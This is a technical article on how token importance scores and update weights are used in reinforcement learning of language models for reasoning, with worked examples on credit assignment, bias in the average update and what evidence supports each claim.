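# Standards of evidence for importance scores that weight training updates

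## Importance scores in training, and what each one claims

An importance score is a number that a training method gives to part of a language model's output to represent how much that part matters. The part may be a token (a word or word fragment), a step of reasoning, or a patch of a generated image. The method scales each part's share of the training update by a factor derived from its score, so the model learns more from some parts of a response than from others. This is one approach to credit assignment, the reinforcement learning problem of deciding which of many actions earned a reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) catalogues 56 credit-assignment methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026. They use signals ranging from the model's own uncertainty to a second model's evaluation. A method can train a good model even if its score doesn't measure importance,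 and "importance" itself has several meanings.

### One verdict, thousands of tokens

Most of these scores are used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way of training models to reason about mathematics and code. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling one token at a time from these probabilities produces a complete response, called a rollout. A program compares the final answer with the known solution and returns a reward, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is the only feedback the policy receives. A rollout for a school-level problem is about 500 tokens long, and Zhang puts the average for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 23,000 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

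The usual way to spread the reward over the tokens is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G rollouts. Each rollout i then receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The formula gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so in a correct solution the opening "Let" and the final digit both get +1.73.

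An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about the size of the policy, to estimate the chance of success at each token. GRPO doesn't use this second network, so it loses the token-level distinctions. *DeepSeekMath* also described a variant in which a separate model rewards each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it. The version with one reward per response became more common.

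Many experiments on importance scores use *DAPO* (2025), a later recipe, as their baseline. It keeps the GRPO advantage but changes other parts of the method. DAPO averages the loss over all tokens at once, whereas GRPO averages within each rollout and then across rollouts, which gives a token in a long response less weight than a token in a short one. DAPO also discards prompts on which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, because all the advantages there are zero. It drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model and adds a penalty for overly long responses.

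Even uniform credit avoids reinforcing some irrelevant words. If all eight rollouts in the example open with the same word, then under DAPO's averaging the first update pushes that word up twice by 1.73 and down six times by 0.58, and the pushes cancel. They may not cancel for a phrase that occurs in only some of the rollouts. If "Let me think" happens to appear in the two rollouts that are pushed up, it gains probability by chance, and only further sampling will average this out. Importance scores are appealing because they might reduce this noise.

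### The update weight, and the ratio beside it

The factor that a method derives from its score and applies to a token's update is the update weight, w. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, write the weighted loss in its simplest form:

```
L = −(1/N) · Σ_i Σ_t  w_i,t · A_i · log π(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t)
```

Here x is the prompt, y_i,t is the token at position t of rollout i, π is the probability the policy assigns to that token given everything before it, and N is the number of tokens in the group. Setting every w to 1 recovers the uniform loss. A weight of 0 removes the token from the update, and a weight of 2 doubles its contribution. In most of these methods the weights are never negative, so they can't change whether the update raises or lowers a token's probability. In a wrong rollout, the update still lowers the probability of every correct step with a nonzero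 weight.

The weight is easy to confuse with the importance-sampling ratio, which PPO, GRPO and DAPO all use. That ratio is the probability the current policy gives a token divided by the probability under the slightly older policy that generated the rollout. The algorithms include it because they often make several updates on one batch of rollouts, and they clip it to keep each round of updates small. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, for example, a token that had probability 0.01 stops gaining probability once it reaches 0.012 (DAPO raises the limit to 1.28 so that such tokens can gain more). The ratio measures how far the policy has moved, not the token's role in the solution. It always equals 1 when the policy trains only on rollouts it has just generated, as Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*.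 Notation adds to the confusion, since Li and colleagues use w for the ratio and Khandoga and colleagues use it for the weight. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, have both in one objective and call them w and ρ.

Each method converts its scores into weights, and methods differ in this conversion as much as in the scores themselves. Some keep a top fraction of tokens and set the rest to zero. Khandoga and colleagues rescale their scores linearly to a range from 0.5 to 4. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues use each token's percentile within its own response, because their raw scores vary so much that other conversions would put nearly all the weight on a few tokens. Zhao and colleagues make the weight decay exponentially with a token's rank. A training run therefore tests a score and a conversion together, and either may be the reason it fails.

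### The families of score

The scores that take the least compute come from the policy's own computation. The best known is predictive entropy, the policy's uncertainty about the next token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) train only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, which they call forks. Predictive entropy is a property of the position rather than the word that fills it, so the same word can score high in one sentence and low in another. Other token-level scores use attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier positions. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores a token by the average attention it receives from later tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) instead uses attention entropy, which measures how widely a token's own attention spreads over earlier positions.

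A second group of methods scores each token by how far two predictions for its position diverge. The predictions may come from two policies or from one policy under two prompts. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compare a model before and after RLVR and try the divergence as a weight. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues compare one policy's predictions for the original question with its predictions for the same question plus an instruction to answer wrongly. They also apply the idea to image generation, where each token is a patch of the picture, so the score picks out regions.

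*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) scores text tokens in models that reason about a given image. It compares the model's predictions from the true image with its predictions from a corrupted copy. A large gap marks a token that depends on the image's content. The method uses the scores to mask tokens and averages them to weight whole responses. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) adapts the comparison to sort tokens for analysis, removing the image instead of corrupting it.

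To compute a masking score, Khandoga and colleagues replace a stretch of reasoning with placeholder tokens and record how far the probability of the final answer falls. They mask spans such as "23 + 45 = 68" instead of single tokens, partly because a lone "+" is not a step of reasoning and partly to save compute. Masking spans takes five to ten extra passes through the model per response, compared with 200 to 500 for masking every token separately.

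Monte Carlo value estimates take the most computation. The method stops at some point in a rollout, has the policy finish the solution several times from there, and uses the fraction of correct endings as the value of that point. Zhang describes VinePPO, which does this at the token level, and SPO, which does it for segments of reasoning.

Process reward models are separate models that score each step. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) calls them the dominant approach to fine-grained credit, though its own method instead scores spans by the distance between the policy's internal states in correct and incorrect rollouts. The term "process reward model" covers two kinds of judgement. According to Zhang, Math-Shepherd learns from labels that depend on whether sampled continuations of a step reach the right answer, so its scores estimate future success. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and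 colleagues, 2025) instead prompts a general-purpose language model to list the steps that contain errors, regardless of their consequences. A step that restates the question is correct by that standard, even though it may contribute nothing.

Few of these methods check directly whether changing a token would change the result. Zhao and colleagues list seven earlier ways of reweighting tokens and count only one that measures how much replacing a token shifts the final answer. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) makes a similar criticism of recent methods that use no outside judge, saying that they estimate importance from "intrinsic heuristics" alone.

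### Influence, room to learn and training benefit

Calling part of a response important can mean that it has influence, so that changing it would probably have changed this answer. It can also mean that there is room to learn, so that an update there improves the policy more than an equal update elsewhere. Or it can mean that there is a training benefit, so that a run weighted by the score ends with a better model than a run without it.

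Papers easily treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Khandoga and colleagues measure influence, train with the score and with its inverse, and take the poorer results of the inverse as confirmation that the score captures "genuine causal structure". They are inferring influence from training benefit. Wang and colleagues make the same inference with a different score when they conclude from good results with high-entropy tokens that those tokens determine the direction of the reasoning.

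An arithmetic example shows why the inference is unsafe. A crate holds 12 trays of 15 eggs, and 23 eggs break. How many are whole? Suppose a rollout reads "So we multiply trays by eggs: 12 × 15 = 180, and 180 − 23 = 157." The table gives made-up numbers for three of the rollout's tokens, with only one serious alternative at each position.

| Token | Alternative | Probability of the token | Chance of a right answer with the token | Chance with the alternative | 1 − probability |
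|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | First | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| multiply | add | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 180 | 170 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

"180" and "multiply" have the same influence on the answer, since writing 170 would ruin it as surely as adding the numbers would. But the policy already writes 180 in 999 cases out of 1,000, so there is almost nothing left to teach it at that token. The last column quantifies this. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show from the gradient, in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, that the push on a sampled token's raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is the advantage multiplied by one minus the token's probability. Even under uniform credit, then, "180" gets a push 400 times smaller than "multiply" does. Tokens in standard training share a multiplier, but their updates can differ enormously, so Khandoga and colleagues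 are not strictly correct when they complain that it gives "Let me think" the same gradient update as a critical calculation.

At "So", by contrast, the policy is undecided between two openings, but the choice makes no difference to the answer. Entropy is highest here (0.69, against 0.67 for "multiply" and 0.008 for "180"), and a ranking by entropy would put "So" first. He and colleagues therefore treat entropy as an upper limit on the credit a token can deserve, not as an estimate of that credit. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that requires both uncertainty and an effect on the answer. Their "forking value" is how much the chance of success varies across the tokens the policy might write next. It is about 0.19 for "multiply", less than 0.001 for "180" and zero for "So".

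In the rare rollout where the policy does write 170, that token has a probability of only 0.001, so the update pushes against it almost as strongly as it can, and rightly so. A mask based on entropy would discard this update because the policy is nearly certain at that position. Discarding it matters little on average because the error is so rare, but a score that is right about a position can still be wrong about the token a particular rollout put there.

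The same split explains why some published results seem to contradict each other. Using masking, Khandoga and colleagues find that chains of calculation are eleven times as common among the most critical spans as among those of low importance. Wang and colleagues find pieces of mathematical expressions among the lowest-entropy tokens, and the Qwen Pilot Team find that numerals and operators dominate the positions where RLVR barely changes the policy's predictions. These findings are compatible because the answer depends on the calculations, but the policy could already do most of them before training.

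Whether a score improves training has to be tested separately, because weighting updates by it also changes things unrelated to importance, such as the overall size of the update, the balance between correct and wrong rollouts, and the length of the responses the policy learns to write. Zhao and colleagues' smooth weighting matched their measured forking values better than a plain cut at the top 20% of each response did, but the two methods reached similar accuracy over three training runs each.

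### Which evidence bears on which claim

Zhang sorts evidence about credit into four tiers. The highest is reruns that restore the exact state before an action, and the lowest is predictive proxies, which are easily computed scores that stand in for the quantity of interest. In Zhang's view, a score can be useful at any tier if the claim made for it does not exceed the evidence. Process reward models and language-model judges belong in the lowest tier until someone calibrates them against real continuations or interventions.

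Theory mainly provides evidence about room to learn. A derivation can show how a weight changes the expected update or set a limit on what the model could learn from a token, but it cannot show whether a particular answer depended on a particular step. Correlational analysis compares a score with another measure without changing the text or the model. It can reveal that a score is a bad proxy, but it cannot establish any of the three claims by itself, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* warns that much analysis of token importance stops at correlation.

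Measuring influence requires changing something and comparing the outcomes. Counterfactual resampling regenerates a response many times from a chosen step and compares the outcomes with those obtained when the original step is kept. Direct intervention masks or swaps a piece of text, an input or an internal state and measures the effect. The results of both methods depend on the replacement chosen and on how the response continues afterwards. Both also need a check on how often two runs with the same setup give different results.

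Only training can settle the other two claims, room to learn and training benefit. Runs that update only the highest-scoring tokens come closest to testing room to learn, though they also change how much text the policy trains on. A test of training benefit has to include control runs that are identical except that the weights are random, reversed or shuffled, because unequal weights might help or hurt regardless of which score set them.

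A score that passes its tests may not stay valid. One way to check is to reward the score directly and see whether the policy can raise it without improving what it stands for, since that would undermine any training benefit that depends on the score. Another is to repeat the measurements during training and see whether a finding about influence or room to learn at one checkpoint still holds at the next. Zhao and colleagues fitted their weights to the starting policy and found that the fitted pattern shifted during training, in opposite directions for correct and wrong responses.

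## What theory says a weight does to the update

Uniform credit gives noisy updates that move the policy in the right direction on average. A weight can reduce the noise, but it can also change the average update. Whether it changes the average depends on what information the score uses.

### The average update

Let s be the text before a token (the prompt and everything written so far), R the reward and b the baseline. Let g be the gradient of the sampled token's log probability. Moving the parameters a small step in this direction makes that token more likely. The unweighted update is the sum of (R − b) · g over the tokens of a rollout.

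The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so g averages to zero over the tokens the policy might write at s. Multiplying g by anything fixed before the policy picks the token still gives an average of zero. Subtracting such a baseline therefore doesn't change the average update, as *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) proves for a baseline computed from earlier rollouts. GRPO's group mean isn't fixed beforehand, because it includes the rollout's own reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average update to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight, without changing its direction.

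What survives the averaging is the difference between tokens. Let Q(s,a) be the chance of a right answer if the policy writes token a at s and then continues as usual, and let V(s) be the chance before it picks a token. The average contribution of the position is then

```
Σ_a  π(a|s) · [Q(s,a) − V(s)] · g(a)
```

The bracketed term is the token's true advantage. In the egg problem, a rollout starts with a 0.59 chance of success. "So" leaves that chance unchanged, "multiply" raises it by 0.36, "180" raises it by about 0.001, and later tokens in a correct solution add the remaining 0.05. Uniform credit with a baseline of 0.59 gives +0.41 to every token of a correct rollout and −0.59 to every token of a wrong one. For "So", these credits average to zero (0.59 × 0.41 − 0.41 × 0.59 = 0).

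Now multiply each token's term by a weight w. The policy then learns as if the token's advantage were

```
Ã(s,a) = E[ w · (R − b) | s, a ]
       = E[w | s,a] · (Q(s,a) − b)  +  Cov(w, R | s,a)
```

How a weight w changes a token's effective advantage depends on what w is computed from. If w depends only on the preceding text s, it factors out of the average, its covariance with the reward is zero, and the baseline cancels as it does without a weight. The position then makes its correct contribution, multiplied by w. If w depends on the sampled token, different tokens at the same position get different multipliers and the baseline no longer cancels. If w depends on later text, the covariance matters too, and a token gains credit merely because its weight tends to be higher when the answer is right.

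Suppose the policy can continue a solution by using algebra or by listing cases. Both succeed half the time, and the baseline is 0.5. Algebra has weight 1.5 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, while listing cases always has weight 1.

| Continuation | Success: chance × weight × (R − b) | Failure: chance × weight × (R − b) | Effective advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.5 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.25 | +0.125 |
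| Listing cases | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.25 | 0 |

The update raises the probability of algebra, although the two are equally good. With exact average updates, that probability keeps rising until the policy almost always chooses algebra, while accuracy stays at 50%.

The same weights can also make the policy worse. Suppose listing cases succeeds 60% of the time and the baseline follows the policy's success rate. When the policy chooses each continuation half the time, the baseline is 0.55 and the effective advantages are 0.0625 for algebra and 0.05 for listing cases. The gap in favour of algebra is 0.025 times algebra's current probability, so it stays positive and the policy drifts towards algebra, even though algebra fails more often.

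Zhao and colleagues show that the squared distance between the weighted update and the true gradient is at most L · B² times the expected sum, over tokens, of the squared difference between w · A and the token's change in the chance of success. L is the maximum response length and B is an upper limit on the size of g. A weight therefore keeps the update close to the true gradient if w · A tracks those changes closely, though when L is in the thousands it has to track them very closely for the bound to be informative. A large bound doesn't show that a weight is bad, because uniform credit misses the changes badly at almost every token and its update still has zero average error.

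### Which weights shift the average

Predictive entropy is a property of the position, so using it directly as a weight only rescales the update there. This can stop being true when the score is converted to a weight. If a method keeps the top 20% of tokens in each response, whether it keeps a given token depends partly on the entropies of later tokens. In a long response this effect is probably small, though not zero, because one token choice hardly moves the cutoff.

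*ARCA* (2026) argues that the estimator "remains on-policy" when weights use only quantities available at sampling time, such as log-probabilities or entropy. The data are on-policy, but that doesn't guarantee that the update points in the right direction on average. Entropy is available before the policy samples a token, whereas the log-probability of the sampled token depends on which token it was. The paper also makes the weights in a response sum to 1, so each weight depends on the whole response.

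*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives larger weights to tokens that had low probability. Suppose a common token and a rare one at the same position both lead to success 80% of the time, the baseline is 0.25, and the rare token's weight is doubled. The effective advantages are 0.55 for the common token and 1.10 for the rare one, so the policy shifts towards the rare one. If both succeed only 5% of the time, the effective advantages are −0.20 and −0.40, and the policy shifts away from the rare one. The weighting therefore spreads probability out where the policy beats the baseline and concentrates it where the policy falls short. This might be useful for exploration, but it doesn't identify which token is better.

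Attention received from later tokens depends on later text by definition. This dependence could easily produce the pattern in the algebra example, since a successful solution may keep referring back to an equation that a failed attempt abandons. The weight in *GRAIL* (2026) also depends on later text, because it estimates how sensitive the final answer is to each token. Scores from masking have the same dependence. Averaging a score over many continuations from the same prefix could remove it, but that takes about as much compute as measuring the chance of success directly.

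Most implementations block gradients through the score, treating w as a constant when they differentiate the loss. He and colleagues do this to stop entropy from becoming a training target itself, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* does the same with attention entropy. Blocking removes the direct incentive to change the parameters so that w rises, but the effective advantage is still biased because rollouts with larger weights count for more in the average. The algebra example has this bias even though it never differentiates w.

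Keeping weights nonnegative doesn't solve the problem either. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, prove that in supervised fine-tuning a nonnegative weight can't reverse a token's own direct update. In reinforcement learning, the update averaged over rollouts can still reverse. Suppose three tokens are equally likely and have true advantages of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4, and a score gives them weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The effective advantages are 0.6, 0.05 and −0.2, with a mean of 0.15. The second token is now below the mean and loses probability, although it is better than the policy's average choice.

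Letting the weight depend on the future is harmless if the reward is 0 or 1 and the weight depends only on the prefix and the outcome. The effective advantage is then a linear function of Q(s,a), so each position keeps its correct direction. Training only on correct rollouts and training only on wrong ones therefore push the update in the same direction at a given prefix, on average. He and colleagues find that the two behave differently, but this must have other causes, such as sampling noise, repeated updates on one batch or how much each prompt counts. The algebra example differs because weight and success were related differently for the two continuations.

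### When the update has no objective

Even a weight that depends only on the prefix can produce an update that is not the gradient of any objective, where an objective is a function with one value for each setting of the parameters. For any smooth objective, the slope along one parameter changes with a second parameter at the same rate as the slope along the second changes with the first. If the corresponding rates for an update's components differ, no such objective exists.

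Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied this test to a common shortcut. Many reinforcement learning methods discount rewards, counting a reward k steps ahead at γ^k of its value, with γ below 1. The correct gradient of the discounted objective also multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. All eight algorithms in a popular software library leave this factor out, and only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions it. Omitting the factor gives later steps extra weight.

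Their counterexample carries over directly to token weights. Suppose a two-token response is correct only if both tokens are right, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ controlled by separate parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The chance of success is p₁p₂. Give the first token weight w and the second weight 1:

```
update along θ₁ = w · p₁′ · p₂        its change with θ₂ = w · p₁′ · p₂′
update along θ₂ =     p₁  · p₂′       its change with θ₁ =     p₁′ · p₂′
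```

Here a prime marks the derivative of a probability with respect to its own parameter. The two rates agree only if w is 1. (In the original, γ appears where w does here.)

The theorem concerns what happens as the policy changes and generates new rollouts. For one batch, with the rollouts and weights held constant, the weighted loss is an ordinary function and the computer follows its gradient. Nota and Thomas say that the theorem doesn't rule out such fixed-batch losses, including PPO's. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) puts the finding more strongly, citing it as showing that the shortcut is not the gradient of any objective. The October 2026 revision of the original says only that it "need not" be one, since in one-step episodes, for example, the missing factor makes no difference.

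The lack of an objective isn't always harmful. In the two-token case, both parts of the update stay positive and the policy still learns to get both tokens right, but training loses the usual guarantee of convergence.

Weights can make the update harmful when the same parameters control choices at different positions. Suppose one parameter sets how often the policy rechecks a step. At hard steps, rechecking raises the chance of success by 0.30, and at easy steps it lowers it by 0.15 because the response may run out of room. If the two kinds of step are equally common, the true gradient points towards more rechecking (0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15). If a score gives easy steps three times the weight, the sum becomes 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, and the update reduces rechecking even though each position's contribution has the correct sign.

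Nota and Thomas give a more extreme example where a single parameter governs the action in every state. One action leads to a total reward of 99 and the other to −99, and exact average updates drive the policy to the second. But their update also ignores all future rewards in that example (γ is 0), which an RLVR update does not. The example therefore shows how bad the outcome can get, but it doesn't isolate the effect of token weights.

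*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) gives a closer analogue. In its example, a policy learns from actions chosen by a different policy, and the learner is given exact values, so only the weighting of states can go wrong. A start state leads to one of two further states, which the learner can't tell apart but which have different best actions. The policy supplying the data visits the first of these states 12.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. Weighting by those frequencies favours the action that suits the second state. This makes the route through the first state look worse from the start state, so the learner gradually abandons it and ends with a worse policy than the near-optimal one it started with.

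The correct weights, which Imani and colleagues call emphatic, also account for how often the learner's own choices lead to each state. Without discounting, the learner's initial 90% preference for the first route would give the two states weights of 0.575 and 0.425, reversing their order. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) notes that the first attempt at a theorem for this setting held only for tabular policies, which have separate parameters for each state. A state's correct weight depends on how the policy reaches it, which a score computed at a single token doesn't measure.

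These are small constructed problems. A language model has billions of parameters and can often distinguish hard steps from easy ones, so the examples don't show how often weighted training goes wrong. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the discount factor work well in practice, but call the reason an open question.

### Why a random subset is different

Training on a random fifth of the tokens also uses weights, but sets them at random, regardless of the text. If a method keeps each token with probability p and divides the kept tokens' contributions by p, every token contributes its full amount on average. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) takes this correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from survey sampling. The correction also works when tokens have different probabilities of being kept, if the method divides each kept token's contribution by that token's probability.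 The paper applies it to rollouts cut at random points, training only on the text before the cut. Earlier tokens are kept more often, so they get a smaller multiplier. Because a cut removes all later tokens together, the errors from separate tokens are not independent.

The price is noise. For independent coin tosses, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* derives the approximate error:

```
E‖g_random − g_full‖²  ≈  (1 − p) / (p·T) · V̄
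```

T is the number of tokens, V̄ is the average squared length of a single token's gradient, and g_full is the average gradient over all the tokens. Token gradients point in many directions and largely cancel, so suppose V̄ is 100 times the squared length of g_full. With p = 0.2, the expected cosine similarity between the random-subset gradient and the full one is about 0.75 for a response of 500 tokens and 0.98 for one of 8,000. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction.)

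If random-subset training nearly matches full training, as it did in that paper's runs, the result shows that token updates are redundant, not that any particular tokens are important. The derivation doesn't cover a subset chosen by score, as the paper states. A rule that always keeps the top 20% of tokens by score gives every other token a zero chance of selection, so dividing by the selection probability can't correct for their absence.

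A score could still set each token's chance of being kept without biasing the average update. Training would keep high-scoring tokens more often, give every token some chance, and divide each kept token's contribution to the update by its chance. This works even for scores that depend on later text, because the correction is applied to each finished rollout separately. A poor score would then only waste computation or add noise.

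### Entropy as a limit on credit

Theory can also limit how much credit a position could deserve. He and colleagues start from hindsight. Among all the rollouts that pass through a given prefix, compare the next tokens in those that succeed with the next tokens in those that fail. If the outcome depends on the token, the two distributions differ from the policy's own. The average size of this shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals the mutual information between token and outcome, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

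```
I(token; R | s) = H(token | s) − H(token | R, s) ≤ H(token | s)
```

H(token | s) is the predictive entropy. The term subtracted from it is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the outcome is known, which can't be negative, so the difference is at most the predictive entropy. The two are equal only if the prefix and the outcome together determine the token.

The table applies this to the egg problem, in natural-log units. Its last column gives the Relative Surprisal Index, a score that combines entropy with the sampled token's probability.

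| Sampled token | Its probability | Entropy at the position | Information about the outcome | Relative Surprisal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| multiply | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.478 | 0.24 |
| 180 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.87 |
| 170 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.003 | about −870 |

"So" has the highest limit, but its average credit is zero. An upper limit can rule out large average credit at a position but can't show that there is any, so He and colleagues call high entropy a necessary but not sufficient condition.

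The limit also stops being informative at high entropies. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't exceed the uncertainty about the outcome either. At a prefix where the policy succeeds 90% of the time, that uncertainty is 0.33 nats, so token entropy above 0.33 nats doesn't make more credit possible, even if the policy spreads its probability over fifty words.

Entropy limits hindsight evidence only on average, so a single token can exceed the bound. He and colleagues measure a token's hindsight evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the probability of the observed outcome. Mistakenly writing 170 raises the chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.95, which gives a value of 2.9 at a position whose entropy is 0.008. The average stays within the bound because the policy makes this mistake only once in a thousand attempts.

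### The Relative Surprisal Index

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, introduced this index because entropy alone can't distinguish 180 from 170:

```
RSI = 1 + log π(a|s) / H(s)
```

The index can't exceed 1, and it averages zero over the tokens the policy might write at a position. A negative value means the sampled token was more surprising than usual there. The method trains only on tokens whose index lies between −6 and an upper bound. That bound is 0.95 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.9 for 3 billion and 0.8 for 7 billion.

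The paper supports the index, RSI, with a theorem about logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Let T be the length of the gradient of the sampled token's log probability with respect to the logits, and let H be the entropy. As the sampled token's logit rises, log T changes at the rate −π(a|s) and log H at the rate −π(a|s) · RSI, where π(a|s) is the token's probability. The first rate divided by the second is 1/RSI. The theorem requires that the entropy is above zero, that the index isn't zero and that no other logit changes. A real training step changes many logits at once, and the general formula in the paper's appendix doesn't reduce to 1/RSI.

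Lv and colleagues infer from the theorem and the index's zero average that tokens with moderate values "may have more influence on gradient updates" than those with extreme ones. The derivation doesn't support this, because the rate for T is −π(a|s) whatever the index is, and the ratio grows when the index is near zero only because entropy stops responding to the change. The theorem also doesn't include the reward, so the index would be the same if answers were marked correct at random.

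With the settings for the 3-billion-parameter model, the filter would keep "So", which doesn't affect the answer, and discard 170, the only token in the table that ruins the solution. "So" has an index of exactly zero, where the theorem doesn't apply.

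## Checking a score by correlation

A score has to be tested on real responses, because a derivation like the one behind the Relative Surprisal Index can't show how it behaves on them. The easiest test is to compute the score on some responses and check whether it agrees with another score, with human judgement or with content that a reader would recognise as important. Attention scores need one extra pass over each finished response, which Li, Dong and colleagues put at 2.2% of a training step for a model with 4 billion parameters generating up to 1,024 tokens. Replacing tokens one at a time takes far longer. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a parallel version made training 4.2 times slower per token.

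### Two attention scores that peak together

Whenever a model processes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions up to that token. Li, Dong and colleagues sort the heads by how far back they look on average and take the groups with the shortest and longest range (the bottom and top 30%, for example). Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) measures how far a token looks back in the short-range heads, and counts any distance beyond a window W as W. Future attention influence (FAI) is the average attention that a token receives from later tokens in the long-range heads:

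```
WAAD_t = Σ_{s ≤ t}  A_short(t,s) · min(t − s, W)
FAI_s  = average of A_long(t,s) over later tokens t
```

A_short(t,s) is the weight that token t puts on position s, averaged over the short-range heads, and A_long is the same for the long-range heads. Suppose a token puts 0.7 of its weight on the previous token, 0.2 on the one before that and 0.1 on a word thirty places back. Distances are capped at W = 10, so its WAAD is 0.7 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.1. If the weights are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 instead, WAAD rises to 6.5. WAAD tends to peak where a new phrase begins, because the last few words no longer determine what comes next. The paper proposes that reasoning has a "preplan-and-anchor" rhythm, in which a high-WAAD token introduces a step, and that token or the one right after it has high FAI, meaning that later text keeps attending to it.

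They checked this on 70 school-level maths problems with the model Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Comparison | Observed | Baseline | Where the baseline comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy at WAAD peaks | 0.361 | 0.239 | Average over all response tokens |
| FAI peaks in "receiver" heads that are also FAI peaks in long-range heads | 60.84% | 22.41% | Share of all tokens that are long-range FAI peaks |
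| FAI peaks at or just after a WAAD peak | 52.53% | 36.87% | FAI peaks shuffled to random positions |

The most impressive figure, 60.84%, comes from comparing two versions of FAI. Receiver heads are those in which later tokens concentrate their attention on a few positions, so the two versions apply the same formula to two selections of heads, which may overlap. The result shows that FAI doesn't depend much on how one selects the heads, but not that an independent measure agrees with it.

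The bottom row does compare different scores, and the agreement is weaker. Its baseline is high because more than a third of all positions lie at or just after a WAAD peak. Dividing the excess over chance by the largest possible excess puts such figures on one scale, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On this scale, agreement is 0.50 between the two versions of FAI and 0.25 between FAI and WAAD. Nearly half of the FAI peaks have no WAAD peak at or just before them.

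Li, Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison by depth. The coupling of FAI to WAAD was weakest in the middle third of the layers (51.69% against 41.08%) and strongest in the top third (56.88% against 35.56%). But their training method uses attention from the middle third, which gave the best training results, so a stronger correlation between the two scores didn't mean a more useful training signal.

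### Where scores disagree

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* compares attention entropy with predictive entropy over 97,995 response tokens and finds a correlation of −0.19. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line fit on one score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" tend to appear where the model is unsure what to write but attends to only a few tokens. "Divide" and "minus" tend to be predictable, but the model attends to many tokens when it writes them.

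This is compatible with the higher predictive entropy at WAAD peaks. WAAD and attention entropy both describe how a token attends to earlier text, but they can differ widely. A token that puts all its weight on one position forty places back has the highest possible WAAD, 10, and an attention entropy of zero. An uncertain "Wait" could easily have a high WAAD and a low attention entropy.

For models that reason about images, *Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether predictive entropy finds the tokens that depend on the image. It measures this dependence much as Huang and colleagues do, using image noise and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy include 59% of the 20% that depend most on the image.

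Chance alone would give an overlap of 20%, because a random fifth of the tokens contains, on average, a fifth of any other set. In a response of 500 tokens, each set has 100 members, so the expected overlap by chance is 20 tokens and the reported overlap is 59. On the scale above this is 0.49, almost exactly the agreement between the two versions of FAI. Li, Dong and colleagues treat the FAI agreement as corroboration, whereas Jin and colleagues call theirs "a mere 59%". Both readings are reasonable because the purposes differ. Entropy is clearly related to image dependence, but a method that trains only on the top fifth by entropy skips 41 of the 100 tokens that depend most on the image. Jin and colleagues attribute the misses to the image itself, which can rule out alternatives and leave the model confident. For example, a number copied from a diagram may have very low entropy.

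The overlap reportedly rises with the fraction of tokens kept, as does accuracy after training. Much of the rise in overlap would occur by chance, because two random sets that each contain a fraction k of the tokens share a fraction k of their members on average. At k = 0.8, any two sets must overlap by at least 75%.

### Agreement without importance

Two scores can agree because both track something else. The main suspects are position, response length, token frequency and shared computation.

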